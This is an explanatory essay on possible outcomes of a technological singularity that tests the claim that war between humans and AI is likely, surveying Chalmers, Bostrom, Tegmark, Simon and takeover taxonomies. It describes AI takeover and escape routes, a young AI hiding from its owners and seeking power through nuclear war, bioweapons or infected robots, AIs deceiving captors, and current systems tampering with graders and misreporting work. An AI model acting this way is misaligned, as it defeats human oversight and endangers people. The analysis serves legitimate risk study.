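# Outcomes for humanity and machines after a technological singularity, and whether violent conflict is the likely one

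## What a singularity is and what the claim of likely conflict says

A technological singularity is a point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and improves so fast that events become hard to predict. The idea is older than the AI industry, and people have associated it with very different futures, including an end to disease, the merging of people with machines, and human extinction. The best known, because of films, is a war between humans and machines. Some people think such a war is likely unless we plan to avoid it. To weigh the evidence for or against this claim, we first need to state it more precisely than films do.

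### How the idea developed

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in conversation for a point in accelerating technical progress beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. He seems to have meant ordinary progress. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

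Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because our models of the world would stop working at that point. He also thought Good had left out the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, since every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that forbids the work only ensures that somebody else develops the technology first. His list of possible outcomes includes human extinction and the use of human-like minds as components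 of larger machines, but not war.

Philosophers came late to the subject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with premises that a critic can attack one at a time:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

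Each step is meant to hold "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and thinks that a lack of motivation, or a motivation not to continue, is most likely to stop the process. The dangers he names include the end of the human race and an arms race of warring machines. He then sorts the possible outcomes for humans into four groups.

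Chalmers also noticed that people use the word "singularity" in three senses. The loosest is rapid change with unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which he adopted, is Good's intelligence explosion. The strictest is mathematical, with speed and intelligence going to infinity in a finite time. This could happen in theory if computing speed doubled with every two years of researchers' work, and AIs did the research. The first doubling would take two years. The AIs would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

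No serious researcher expects growth to become literally infinite, and recent work makes even approaching infinity look harder. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the usual model, in which an AI's capability A improves at a rate proportional to A raised to some power. Growth is exponential if the power is exactly 1, and reaches infinity at a definite date if the power is any higher. Other formulas fall between these cases. If the rate is proportional to A × log(A), for example, growth outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord then adds the time each round of the loop takes, from one AI system to its successor. The curve can become vertical only if that time shrinks quickly towards zero, as in the series above, and he thinks it very unlikely to shrink without limit. He considers it more probable that growth will accelerate steeply, settle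 into a fast but steady exponential, and then plateau. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, which is enough to count as a singularity for the question of conflict.

The second and more important ambiguity is which event "singularity" refers to. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, Eden (2016) found that accounts of the singularity share three elements (superintelligence, acceleration and a break in history) but describe two different events. In one, machines surpass humans. In the other, humans merge with their technology and become superintelligent. Writers tend to present the first as a threat and the second as a triumph, and Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on mixing them up. The claim of likely conflict concerns machines that surpass humans, because a war needs two sides and merging blurs the line between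 them. Merging would not guarantee peace, though. Chalmers expected AI built by copying or extending human brains to keep roughly human values, which he counted as a reason for hope. Vinge had been less sure, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly and a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

Three more terms need definitions because writers use them loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the work that humans do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers, or people in general, do not want. An AI can be misaligned without malice or great ability. For example, a program is misaligned in a small way if it raises its test score by tampering with the grader when its makers wanted it to solve the problems.

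### Where matters stand in late 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Twenty-two researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, judge that it has not begun. They conclude that the productivity gains from AI doing AI research are still too small to trigger one, and that newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level. According to Anthropic's own figures, which they cite, AI completed 1% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Present systems still cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

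How fast progress would go after full automation depends on whether extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The historical estimates that Chan and colleagues use suggest that it would. If those returns held and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. Both are big assumptions. Experiments need computing power, training runs take months, and the evidence on whether either would hold progress back is mixed or missing. Ord shows that measuring the growth rate over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the shape of the curve. Dong Jing (2026), reporting on Hinton's paper for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, says Hinton wrote on X on October 3 that many frontier researchers had only recently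 come to believe an explosion could happen soon.

### The conflict claim in four parts

The conflict claim is that violent conflict between humans and AIs is more likely than not unless people deliberately plan to avoid it. "Violent conflict" here means large-scale, sustained fighting in which both humans and AIs use force to get their way.

This definition excludes several things that people often call an AI war. One is a war between states over AI, because the parties to it are human. Chan and colleagues take that danger seriously, since a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may strike first. Another is an AI killing people who never get the chance to fight back.

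Four outcomes are easy to run together:

- **Violent conflict.** Human armies fight for months against AIs that control drones and the factories that build them. Either side might win.
- **Takeover.** AIs gain lasting control over humanity's future. They might do it over a weekend by seizing communications and power grids, before any government has understood what is going on.
- **Disempowerment.** Humans lose lasting influence over their future but may live on. Firms and ministries hand one decision after another to AI because it decides better, until no human could take the decisions back.
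- **Extinction.** No humans remain. An AI that turns ever more land and energy into computers could bring this about without any interest in humans at all.

These can overlap, since a war may end in takeover and a takeover in extinction. But a high probability for one of the last three does not establish how likely the first is.

The claim itself contains four parts, and each can be false while the others are true.

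**Goals conflict.** Humans and AIs cannot both get all they want, even if neither hates the other. Eden reports that nearly all careful accounts of the singularity reject the hostile robot uprising and attribute the danger to indifference. An indifferent AI's goals still conflict with people's if it wants the same land and electricity. Whether it does may depend on how it grows. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which computers take up ever more matter. People could watch the inward kind from a safe distance, but the outward kind would soon compete with them for resources.

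**The two sides have comparable power for some time.** Sustained fighting requires that both sides can keep fighting. In Hutter's outward explosion, humans are so inferior that they can only flee, and soon they cannot do even that. Their goals conflict fiercely with the machines' goals, but there is no war. The faster AI goes from weaker than humanity to much stronger, the shorter the period in which a war could take place.

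**They fight instead of settling.** Parties with opposed goals and similar strength can usually make a deal, and both lose something by fighting. So anyone who claims that conflict is likely needs to explain why humans and AIs would fail to reach a deal or keep one.

**This happens by default.** The first three parts must hold in a world where nobody deliberately plans to prevent what they describe. It is not entirely clear what counts as deliberate planning. Companies test their systems and fix faults for commercial reasons, and laws on property and liability already exist. Deliberate planning must mean more than this, such as the auditors inside AI companies and the international agreements on the pace of development that Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider. If ordinary self-interest is enough to keep the peace, the conflict claim is false, even though war remains possible.

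Splitting the claim this way shows that it can be unlikely even if each part is likely. Suppose each of the first three parts is 70% likely in a world without planning, given that the parts before it hold. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which makes war improbable. Each would need to be about 79% likely for the product to reach one half. These numbers are only an illustration, and multiplying them can understate the chance of war. Two sides might also go to war because they wrongly believe that their goals conflict, and the calculation leaves this out.

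### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibria

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to study the third part. A *payoff* is the value of a result to one party, counting everything that party cares about. Take two bakeries on the same street, each deciding whether to open on Sundays. The payoffs are weekly profits in euros:

| | Bakery B stays closed | Bakery B opens |
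|---|---|---|
| **Bakery A stays closed** | A 500, B 500 | A 200, B 700 |
| **Bakery A opens** | A 700, B 200 | A 400, B 400 |

If B stays closed, A earns more by opening (700 against 500). If B opens, A still earns more by opening (400 against 200). Opening is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, a choice that does better whatever the other party does, and the same holds for B. So both open, and each earns 400, though both would earn more if both stayed closed. Their choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas, and a war in which each side does best to attack first is one of them.

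An equilibrium can exist without dominant strategies. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Each outcome is an equilibrium, but neither person has a side that is best regardless of what the other does.

The bakers' result depends on the rules as well as on the bakers. If the town charges €300 for opening on a Sunday, a bakery that opens alone makes 400 instead of 700, and two that open make 100 each. Staying closed is now dominant, and both earn 500, even though neither baker has become kinder or more trusting. Similarly, a model that predicts war between humans and AIs under one set of laws may predict peace under another. The "unless" in the conflict claim depends on that possibility.

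Applying any of this to machines assumes that they have something like preferences and act on them. Chalmers made the same assumption, but conceded that it might be anthropomorphic and that superintelligent systems might be too foreign for it to be useful to describe them this way.

### Which evidence can test which part

Formal models bear most directly on the third part. The bargaining model of war, which political scientists built for conflicts between states, identifies the conditions under which two parties fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Models of how present law treats AIs also bear on the fourth part, since law sets many of the payoffs if nobody makes further plans. Conceptual arguments about what a superintelligence would want, and how far ahead of humans it would be, address the first two parts. No one has yet been able to observe either.

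Historical and biological cases can show how often encounters between groups of unequal strength ended in long fighting, quick defeat or coexistence. They bear on the second and third parts of the claim to the extent that an AI resembles an army or a competing species. Experiments with current models can show whether AI systems already pursue goals their makers do not want. This is evidence on the first part, but these systems are far weaker than those the claim concerns. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 show what happens outside the laboratory, under the precautions that companies take in practice, so they are also some evidence about the default.

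Expert estimates can address the whole claim at once, but only if the experts were asked about war, not about extinction or loss of control. Studies of fiction don't test any of the four parts, but they can explain why so many people find a war easy to imagine, which is a reason to be careful with first impressions of how likely it is.

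## Published lists of outcomes

Vinge's list of what might follow a singularity included human extinction but no war, and most later lists are similar. Their authors include philosophers, physicists, engineers and hobbyists. Some deduced their categories from a few basic questions, while others collected ideas from novels and from one another, or wrote down whatever came to mind. One can at least argue that a deduced list covers every case, whereas more outcomes can always be added to a brainstormed one. Neither method shows how probable the outcomes are.

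### Chalmers's four options for humans

Chalmers identified four options for humans in a world that contains superintelligent systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans survive but have little or no contact with the AIs, perhaps because one of the two groups inhabits a virtual world. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the AIs but rank below them. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves. The same four options follow from asking whether humans survive, whether they interact with the AIs, and whether they do so as equals. The list is complete if humans can equal a superintelligence only by becoming one.

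Chalmers ranks these options by how good they would be for humans and doesn't estimate how likely they are. He thinks many people would dislike isolation, because it would be like living in a culture that shuts out foreign technology and misses progress made elsewhere. Inferiority may not be workable, since the AIs would run far faster than human brains, and it would greatly reduce the significance of human lives. He concedes that inferiority might be more attractive if the AIs valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still rather live among peers, which leaves integration as the remaining option.

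In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his original article, Chalmers argues that integration will probably require humans who want to match the speed of machines to give up their biological brains entirely. One method would be to freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. Another would replace the neurons one at a time with tiny devices that do the same job. The person's survival depends on two unsolved questions, whether the computer version is conscious and whether it is the same person. Chalmers expects it to be conscious, because he finds it hard to believe that someone's experience could vanish or fade during a gradual replacement without the person noticing.

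If he is wrong about this, integration for everyone would amount to extinction, because unconscious programs would replace people and keep their names. An outside observer might then be unable to tell the best of his four options from the worst.

The list describes where humans end up, so it leaves out war. A war could lead to extinction, isolation or inferiority, because the losing side might die out, withdraw or submit.

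### One power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the possibilities differently in *Superintelligence* (2014), by how many decision-makers would be left at the top. A *singleton* is a world order with a single highest decision-maker that controls its whole domain and permanently prevents any threat to its supremacy. It could be a dominant AI, a tyranny, a world democracy, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce itself. The alternative is a *multipolar* outcome, in which several powers coexist. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world.

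Bostrom reached this division by deduction too, and the two kinds of outcome need different analysis. Life under a singleton would depend mainly on the singleton's goals, while life in a multipolar world would also depend on how the powers trade, compete and threaten one another. Much of Bostrom's discussion of a multipolar world is economic. If companies can copy artificial workers cheaply, human wages may fall below what people need to live on, though people who own capital might still live well. He compares human workers to horses, whose numbers collapsed once machines could do their work. He also considers that a multipolar world might end because one of its powers becomes a singleton.

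A singleton has by definition removed every threat to its rule, so a war could only come before it is established. In a multipolar world, several powers could fight, but the sides need not be humans and machines. Two AIs might fight over territory, each with human allies or with humans trying to stay out of the way. The conflict claim would come true only if humans were one of the powers, at least for a while, and AIs were their main opponents.

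What decides whether one AI can dominate the rest? Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, tried to derive the answer from physical and technical limits. He works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN and first published the paper in Japanese in 2018. He arrives at four scenarios, in order of how many limits AI overcomes:

- **Upper bound.** Machines never learn to act without human instructions.
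- **Ecosystem.** Machines act on their own, but their abilities stop growing before any of them can dominate. They come to depend on one another, and people come to depend on them, so nobody can switch them off, just as nobody can now switch off the internet.
- **Multipolar.** Domination is technically possible, but treaties, politics or rival AIs prevent it for the time being.
- **Singleton.** One AI gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Takahashi defines this as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

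Takahashi thinks an AI must clear several difficult hurdles to become a singleton. To dominate others, it must predict what they will do, and for many problems the work this takes grows exponentially with the number of things to consider. If looking one move further ahead doubles the work, an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power can look only about ten moves further, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The speed of light is another limit, because an AI spread across the planet cannot decide as one mind faster than signals travel between its parts, and copies that decide separately may disagree. A small lead in intelligence is therefore not enough. But an AI that gets ahead by luck could still become a singleton if it uses the time before its rivals catch up to seize resources or technology that make its lead permanent.

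Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: a computer "wakes up", a computer network "wakes up", people join their minds to machines, or biology improves human brains. Takahashi argues that only the first leads at all readily to a singleton, because signal delays limit a network and the last two start from human-level intelligence and human bodies.

If Takahashi is right, AIs of comparable power could coexist for a long time, but it doesn't follow that humans could coexist with them. He compares AIs with one another, and an AI that cannot dominate its rivals might still easily overpower humans, because human brains will not get faster. His definition of a decisive advantage is also demanding, since it requires an answer to every possible move, and armies have often won wars without one.

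### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The best-known list is in *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the list's twelve entries for the institute's website. The second and third columns below follow that summary, and the last column names a weak point in what each arrangement depends on. "Uploads" are human minds that run on computers, and "cyborgs" are people who are partly machine.

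| Scenario | Who rules | What becomes of humans | What could make it break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Nobody in particular; property rights keep the peace | They live beside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences | Cleverer beings seize people's property or trick them out of it |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI, openly | They live under strict rules, and most approve | The AI's idea of a good life is wrong |
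| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, who have abolished property | They live in peace on a guaranteed income | Somebody builds a superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | Humans, except that one AI blocks any other superintelligence | They have slightly less intelligent robots to help them, but technology stops advancing | A danger appears that only better technology could avert |
| Protector god | A hidden AI | They are happy and feel in control; many doubt that the AI exists | The AI stops caring about people's sense of control |
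| Enslaved god | The humans who confine the AI | They gain enormous wealth and technology, for good or ill | The AI escapes, or its owners turn it on other people |
| Conquerors | AI | The AI kills them by a method they don't understand | Nothing that humans could do |
| Descendants | AIs | They make way gracefully and see the AIs as worthy heirs | People refuse to be replaced |
| Zookeeper | AI | Some live on, unhappily, like animals in a zoo | The AI loses its reason for keeping them |
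| 1984 | A human surveillance state | They live under a permanent ban on some AI research | The state falls, or a secret laboratory succeeds |
| Reversion | Human communities like those of the Amish | They return to life before modern technology | Somebody rediscovers the technology |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | They die out by other means before building a superintelligence | Nothing, since nobody is left |

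Tegmark took some of these scenarios from existing sources. The surveillance state comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gatekeeper resembles AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "Nanny AI", which would also slow technical progress to stop people from destroying themselves. A list put together this way has no rule for when it is complete. It also mixes scenarios about how humans treat an AI with scenarios about how they avoid ever having one.

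None of the twelve scenarios is a war between humans and AIs. The conquerors scenario comes closest, but in it people don't understand how they are being killed, so they can hardly fight back. The self-destruction scenario may involve a nuclear war, but one between humans.

The absence of war from Tegmark's list is weaker evidence against the conflict claim than it seems. Tegmark wanted arrangements that might last for millennia. Wars end, so the list would omit them even if they were likely, just as a list of forms of government omits revolutions. Conn's summary of the zookeeper outcome is consistent with the AI coming to power after a long war or without any fighting.

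Two of the scenarios seem especially open to violence. In the libertarian utopia, humans own land that much stronger parties could use, and only respect for the law protects the owners. In the enslaved god, the AI's goals may give it a reason to resist the people who confine it. But an AI clever enough to talk its way out of confinement, or to persuade people to sign away their land, would not need to use force.

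Tegmark also asked readers which future they wanted. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) covers the first 14,866 people to answer on the institute's website. The questions were about whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, what a future civilization should strive for, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. The institute published the results as charts and left the survey open, so the totals kept changing.

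The survey's results are weak evidence of public opinion, because anyone could take part, and many who did had presumably come across the book or already cared about the subject. A large sample doesn't correct for this. Even a representative sample wouldn't show which outcome is likely, because someone can hope for the egalitarian utopia but expect the conquerors. Tegmark never meant the survey as a forecast. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he objected to people asking what will happen. He would rather they decide what they want and try to bring it about.

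Wishes do bear on the "unless" in the conflict claim, since people plan for what they want. A national poll is more useful here than a survey of volunteers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, reports a US poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In the same poll, 73% supported strong regulation and only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute published these numbers alongside a call for a ban, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. Still, the results suggest that most Americans don't want a world in which nobody even tries to plan.

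### Four conflicts with one result

*Will computers revolt?* (Simon, 2019) focuses on conflict between humans and machines. Charles Simon, a software and hardware developer, adapted it from his book for the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The essay contains no formal model or data. Simon asks what makes humans fight each other and whether the same causes would operate between humans and machines. He thinks they mostly would not, because machines have no use for our food or our mates and would be more likely to compete with each other for resources and rank than with us. He sees energy as the one thing both sides need.

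His first scenario is peaceful coexistence. Companies and governments follow computers' advice because it is good. A president is unlikely to unplug a computer that helped win the election, or the Pentagon to scrap machines that helped it win a war. The computers gain control gradually, and if they are patient, most people may never notice.

In the "mad-man" scenario, a despot or a company uses early AGI to seize power. Simon expects more damage from swaying opinion and manipulating markets than from military force. He thinks the danger would pass within a few generations of AGI, because later machines would consider their long-term interests and refuse destructive orders.

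In the "mad-machine" scenario, familiar from films, a computer becomes self-aware and attacks the people who want to disconnect it. Simon finds this unrealistic because self-awareness would develop gradually, an early machine would have no weapons at hand, and it would want to preserve itself only if somebody had programmed it to. He takes a later version more seriously, in which machines come to see humans as a threat or a nuisance because we have failed to deal with overpopulation, war and global warming. If machines rationed energy during a shortage and people died, the survivors might well regard it as an act of war, especially if the machines had kept enough for themselves. He thinks a single machine that turned violent would be less of a problem because other machines would see it as a danger to themselves and destroy it.

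Finally, in the "mad-mankind" scenario, people attack the machines. Simon compares these attackers to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed mechanical looms until soldiers suppressed the movement in 1812. The machines' owners would defend them with the government's help, so humans would be fighting each other. The machines would have little reason to join in, since anyone could restore a destroyed computer from a backup. Simon also doubts that many people would rebel while technology was making their lives more comfortable.

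All four paths end with machines as the dominant intelligence, building a civilization of their own that humans cannot follow. Humans live on comfortably, probably in much smaller numbers, and the machines regard them somewhat as we regard pets. The machines remove the few destructive people. Simon believes humans can still choose how peaceful the transition will be, but not its outcome.

Simon calls disempowerment inevitable, and in his most peaceful scenario humans lose control without noticing. His essay therefore gives little support to the claim that war is likely, even though every scenario in it is about possible conflict. His reassurances about machines are less convincing than his account of how people would hand over control. A machine with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody programs it to want to survive, because it cannot pursue the goal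 otherwise. And his later machines refuse destructive orders only if they are, in his words, "properly-programmed". Most of the dispute about AI risk is about whether people can program them properly.

### What longer lists add

Bart Bussmann published *60+ Possible Futures* on LessWrong. He describes the list as a brainstorm and has extended it with readers' suggestions. It now has 73 entries, 22 without AGI and 51 with it. Many are variations on Tegmark's scenarios, but several are new. In one, a small group such as an AI company aligns an AGI with its own interests and rules the world. In another, an AI permanently fixes the values of 2027 in place, and people later realize that those values were bad. In a third, people build an AGI without knowing it, and it quietly takes over the direction of human affairs.

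Bussmann also includes a scenario in which AIs compete with one another. They mostly ignore humans, who are too weak to be serious competitors, and humans die out even if nobody attacks them, because the AIs leave them too few resources. If the competition became a war, it might also kill humans who took no part in it. In a more hopeful version, some of the AIs care about humans, who survive as long as those AIs can keep up with their competitors.

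Only one of the 73 entries, which Bussmann calls "Terminator AI", describes a war between humans and machines. During a large war between humans, armies come to rely on intelligent drones and robots. A developer's programming error then causes the robots to try to kill everyone instead of only the enemy, and humanity fights back but loses.

One entry in 73 doesn't mean a probability of about 1%, because Bussmann includes any scenario to which he would give at least a 0.01% chance, such as sabotage by aliens. He also lists one kind of extinction twice, once for conscious AI and once for non-conscious AI. Splitting "Terminator AI" by which country's robots went wrong would add dozens of war scenarios to the list without making war more likely.

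The same caution applies to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive chart that includes material from 2026. It shows 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist, plus eight routes to an AI takeover, and links each to a story that it resembles. The horizontal axis shows how much control humans keep, and the vertical axis shows how well they live. Globaia notes that most of the scenarios involve giving up control, but this reflects which futures the designers thought of and where they placed them. The two axes are still useful because they separate control from wellbeing, which Chalmers's single ranking combines. For example, people under Tegmark's benevolent dictator have little control but live well, while humans govern in his 1984 scenario and people may be miserable.

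Some recent lists cover only catastrophes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) groups the ways nearly everyone might die according to whether anyone intended to kill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from the permanent collapse of civilization and the permanent loss of human influence.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups predictions made by experts into three "doctrines". The dominance doctrine is that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will become strong enough to easily neutralize their opponents' defences. The extinction doctrine is that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and then either die out or permanently lose its influence. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over a large share of human work without fundamentally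 changing civilization or ending it.

None of the three doctrines has a long war between humans and AIs as its central prediction. The dominance doctrine comes closest, but the opponents in it are other human groups or states, which would have little chance of fighting for long against such an overwhelming advantage. These predictions are better evidence than the absence of war from Tegmark's list, because the experts were describing what they expect to happen, including how one side would win. The evidence is still limited, because Amadori and colleagues found that many experts hedge between the doctrines, and sorting predictions into three groups can hide a minority who do expect a war.

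## Sorting outcomes by survival, power and route

Bussmann's brainstormed list of 73 futures can always be extended, and a single future may fit several entries. In a classification, every outcome belongs to exactly one class. People can be classified as "under 40" or "40 or over", for example. Students, parents and pensioners would not work as classes, because some students have children and many workers belong to none of these groups. This matters for forecasting because the probabilities of overlapping or incomplete classes would not add up to 100%.

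The easiest way to meet these requirements is to ask a series of questions, each with a complete set of answers. The resulting classes depend heavily on which question comes first. Three classifications of AI catastrophe each start from a different question, and none has a class for war between humans and machines.

### How powerful is the AI, and who is to blame?

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, first sort catastrophes by the AI's level of power, using eight stages that run from the narrow systems of the 2010s to an AI that spreads through the galaxy. They then sort them by agency, meaning whose decisions or mistakes cause the catastrophe. The ten categories include human error, terrorism, company owners who gamble for profit, a misaligned AI, and several agents whose actions do harm only in combination. Another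 category covers cases where no advanced AI exists to prevent some other disaster. The level of power gives a rough idea of how much time people have to prepare, and the agency shows whose behaviour they need to change.

The stage Turchin and Denkenberger call "young AI", when an AI is somewhat more capable than humans and already improving itself, matters most for the conflict claim. Narrow AI has no reason of its own to fight, and an AI that already rules the planet has no opponents left. A young AI is in danger because its owners could switch it off and rival AIs may soon catch up. Turchin and Denkenberger think it would therefore seek power in much the same way whether its final goal was paperclips or human happiness. If it escaped, people might shut down the internet, cut off electricity worldwide or even use nuclear weapons to stop it.

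An AI in hiding could start a war, but it would be short of time. Turchin and Denkenberger consider three attacks simple enough for it: provoking a nuclear war, releasing a bioweapon, and infecting existing robots with a virus. In a nuclear war, humans would fight one another, and the victims of a bioweapon would have no enemy to fight. Only the infected robots might give human armies an enemy to fight for long. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect an AI that cooperates with its owners to gain power faster than one that has to hide and fight, so the AI that becomes dominant may never have been at war.

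Turchin and Denkenberger's grid meets the two conditions only approximately. A disaster usually has several causes, such as a programmer's slip, a careless manager and a missing law. They assign each disaster to its main contributor, which prevents overlap as long as people agree on the main one. They also admit that some of the most serious risks are probably missing. Leaving out a risk does less harm than leaving out a whole class, because the risk can be added to its class once somebody thinks of it. Empty cells can also prompt people to look for risks, and Turchin and Denkenberger say the grid drew their attention to several neglected ones.

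### Did anyone intend to kill?

The computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort scenarios by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Their *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* covers only omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Its five classes are unintentional omnicide, followed by omnicide through intentional killing by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, and by AI itself. A scenario that fits several classes goes into the first one in that order. Someone who meant to kill only some people but causes nearly everyone's death counts as an intentional killer, much as the law treats a murderer whose bomb also kills bystanders.

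Critch and Tsimerman call the five classes exhaustive. The classes do cover every way humanity could be killed, but they omit extinction from people having too few children.

Each class has a story to illustrate it, and all five stories contain violence. In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels earn more than crops, so they replace farmland, and people starve. Some revolt, and the machines kill them quickly. In the institutional story, robotics companies fight their own governments until one company releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works. Only the story about AI intent includes a long war between AIs and humans, and even there many humans fight for the AIs.

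That war kills a large part of humanity, but not everyone. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule until the AIs have built a robot economy that no longer needs human workers. The AIs then use the living world, including humans, as raw material. We can't infer much about whether a war came first from a class defined by who meant to kill.

### What do humans lose?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, starts with what humans can lose: their biological survival, the capacity to sustain or rebuild a civilization, or their agency, meaning real influence over where civilization is going. The Sienickis say these losses can overlap and that their list of endpoints is not a complete partition.

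Asking separately whether humans survive, whether human civilization survives and whether humans keep their agency turns the list into a proper classification. The yes-or-no answers combine in eight ways, but three are impossible because extinct humans cannot keep a civilization or agency. The remaining five are extinction, survival with both civilization and agency, survival with neither, survival with civilization but no agency (prosperous subjects who have no say), and survival with agency but no civilization (free people who can never rebuild what they lost).

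Overlap also affects how probabilities combine. Suppose humans who survive a disaster have a 70% chance of keeping their civilization and a 70% chance of keeping their agency. Multiplying these gives a 49% chance of keeping both, which is correct only if the two are independent. If the same failures would destroy both, the chance is 70%. If no failure would destroy both, it is 40%. The Sienickis warn against such multiplication for this reason.

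Whether a loss occurs and whether it is permanent are separate questions. A country under AI rule might look the same in 2060 whether or not its people will ever regain control, so describing it in that year isn't enough to establish permanence. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to show why people could not later recover from it. Each further step towards disaster also needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that it could kill the last survivors on a remote island.

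The Sienickis split the total probability of a permanent loss into two parts, one that involves a worldwide catastrophe and one that doesn't. Loss through gradual delegation to machines belongs in the second part. An estimate that covers only wars and disasters therefore understates the total unless the second part has zero probability.

### A decision tree that separates war from the rest

To classify a war between humans and machines, we need to ask how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. Three questions are enough to begin with.

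The first question is whether humans survive. Only biological humans count here, as in the Sienickis' work. Someone who thinks a mind running on a computer is still human would sort some futures differently.

The second is who holds lasting power: humans, AIs, both or neither. "Both" means that each can still affect the long-term future in ways the other cannot simply overrule. All four answers are possible if humans survive, but only "AIs" and "neither" are possible if they don't, which makes six possible results.

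The third is how the result came about:

- **Force.** Somebody imposed it through violence, threats or deception.
- **Agreement.** The parties knowingly accepted it.
- **Drift.** It grew out of many separate decisions, none of which aimed at it.
- **Accident.** Anything else, such as a single failure that nobody intended.

If several routes fit, the earliest on the list applies, as in Critch and Tsimerman's rule. A treaty at the end of a war therefore counts as force. Deception also counts as force, though the name may seem a poor fit, because people whom an AI has tricked haven't knowingly accepted anything and every case needs a place in the tree.

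Six results and four routes give 24 combinations. A war between humans and AIs can occur only in the six combinations where the route is force, and an outcome in one of those six counts as a war only if humans and AIs fought each other on a large scale for a sustained time.

The table applies the tree to Tegmark's twelve scenarios as Conn describes them. Conn doesn't say how most of them would come about, so the fourth column lists every route that seems to fit.

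| Scenario | Do humans survive? | Who holds lasting power? | Routes that fit | Could a war between humans and AIs have led to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Both | Any | Yes, if it ended in a truce |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | AIs | Any | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | Yes | Humans | Any | Yes, if humans won |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Both | Force or agreement | Yes, if people built the gatekeeper to prevent another war |
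| Protector god | Yes | AIs | Force, through deception | No, because people would know that AIs had taken power |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Humans | Force | Yes, if humans captured the AI |
| Conquerors | No | AIs | Force | No, because people never understand the attack |
| Descendants | No | AIs | Agreement or drift | No, because humans leave gracefully |
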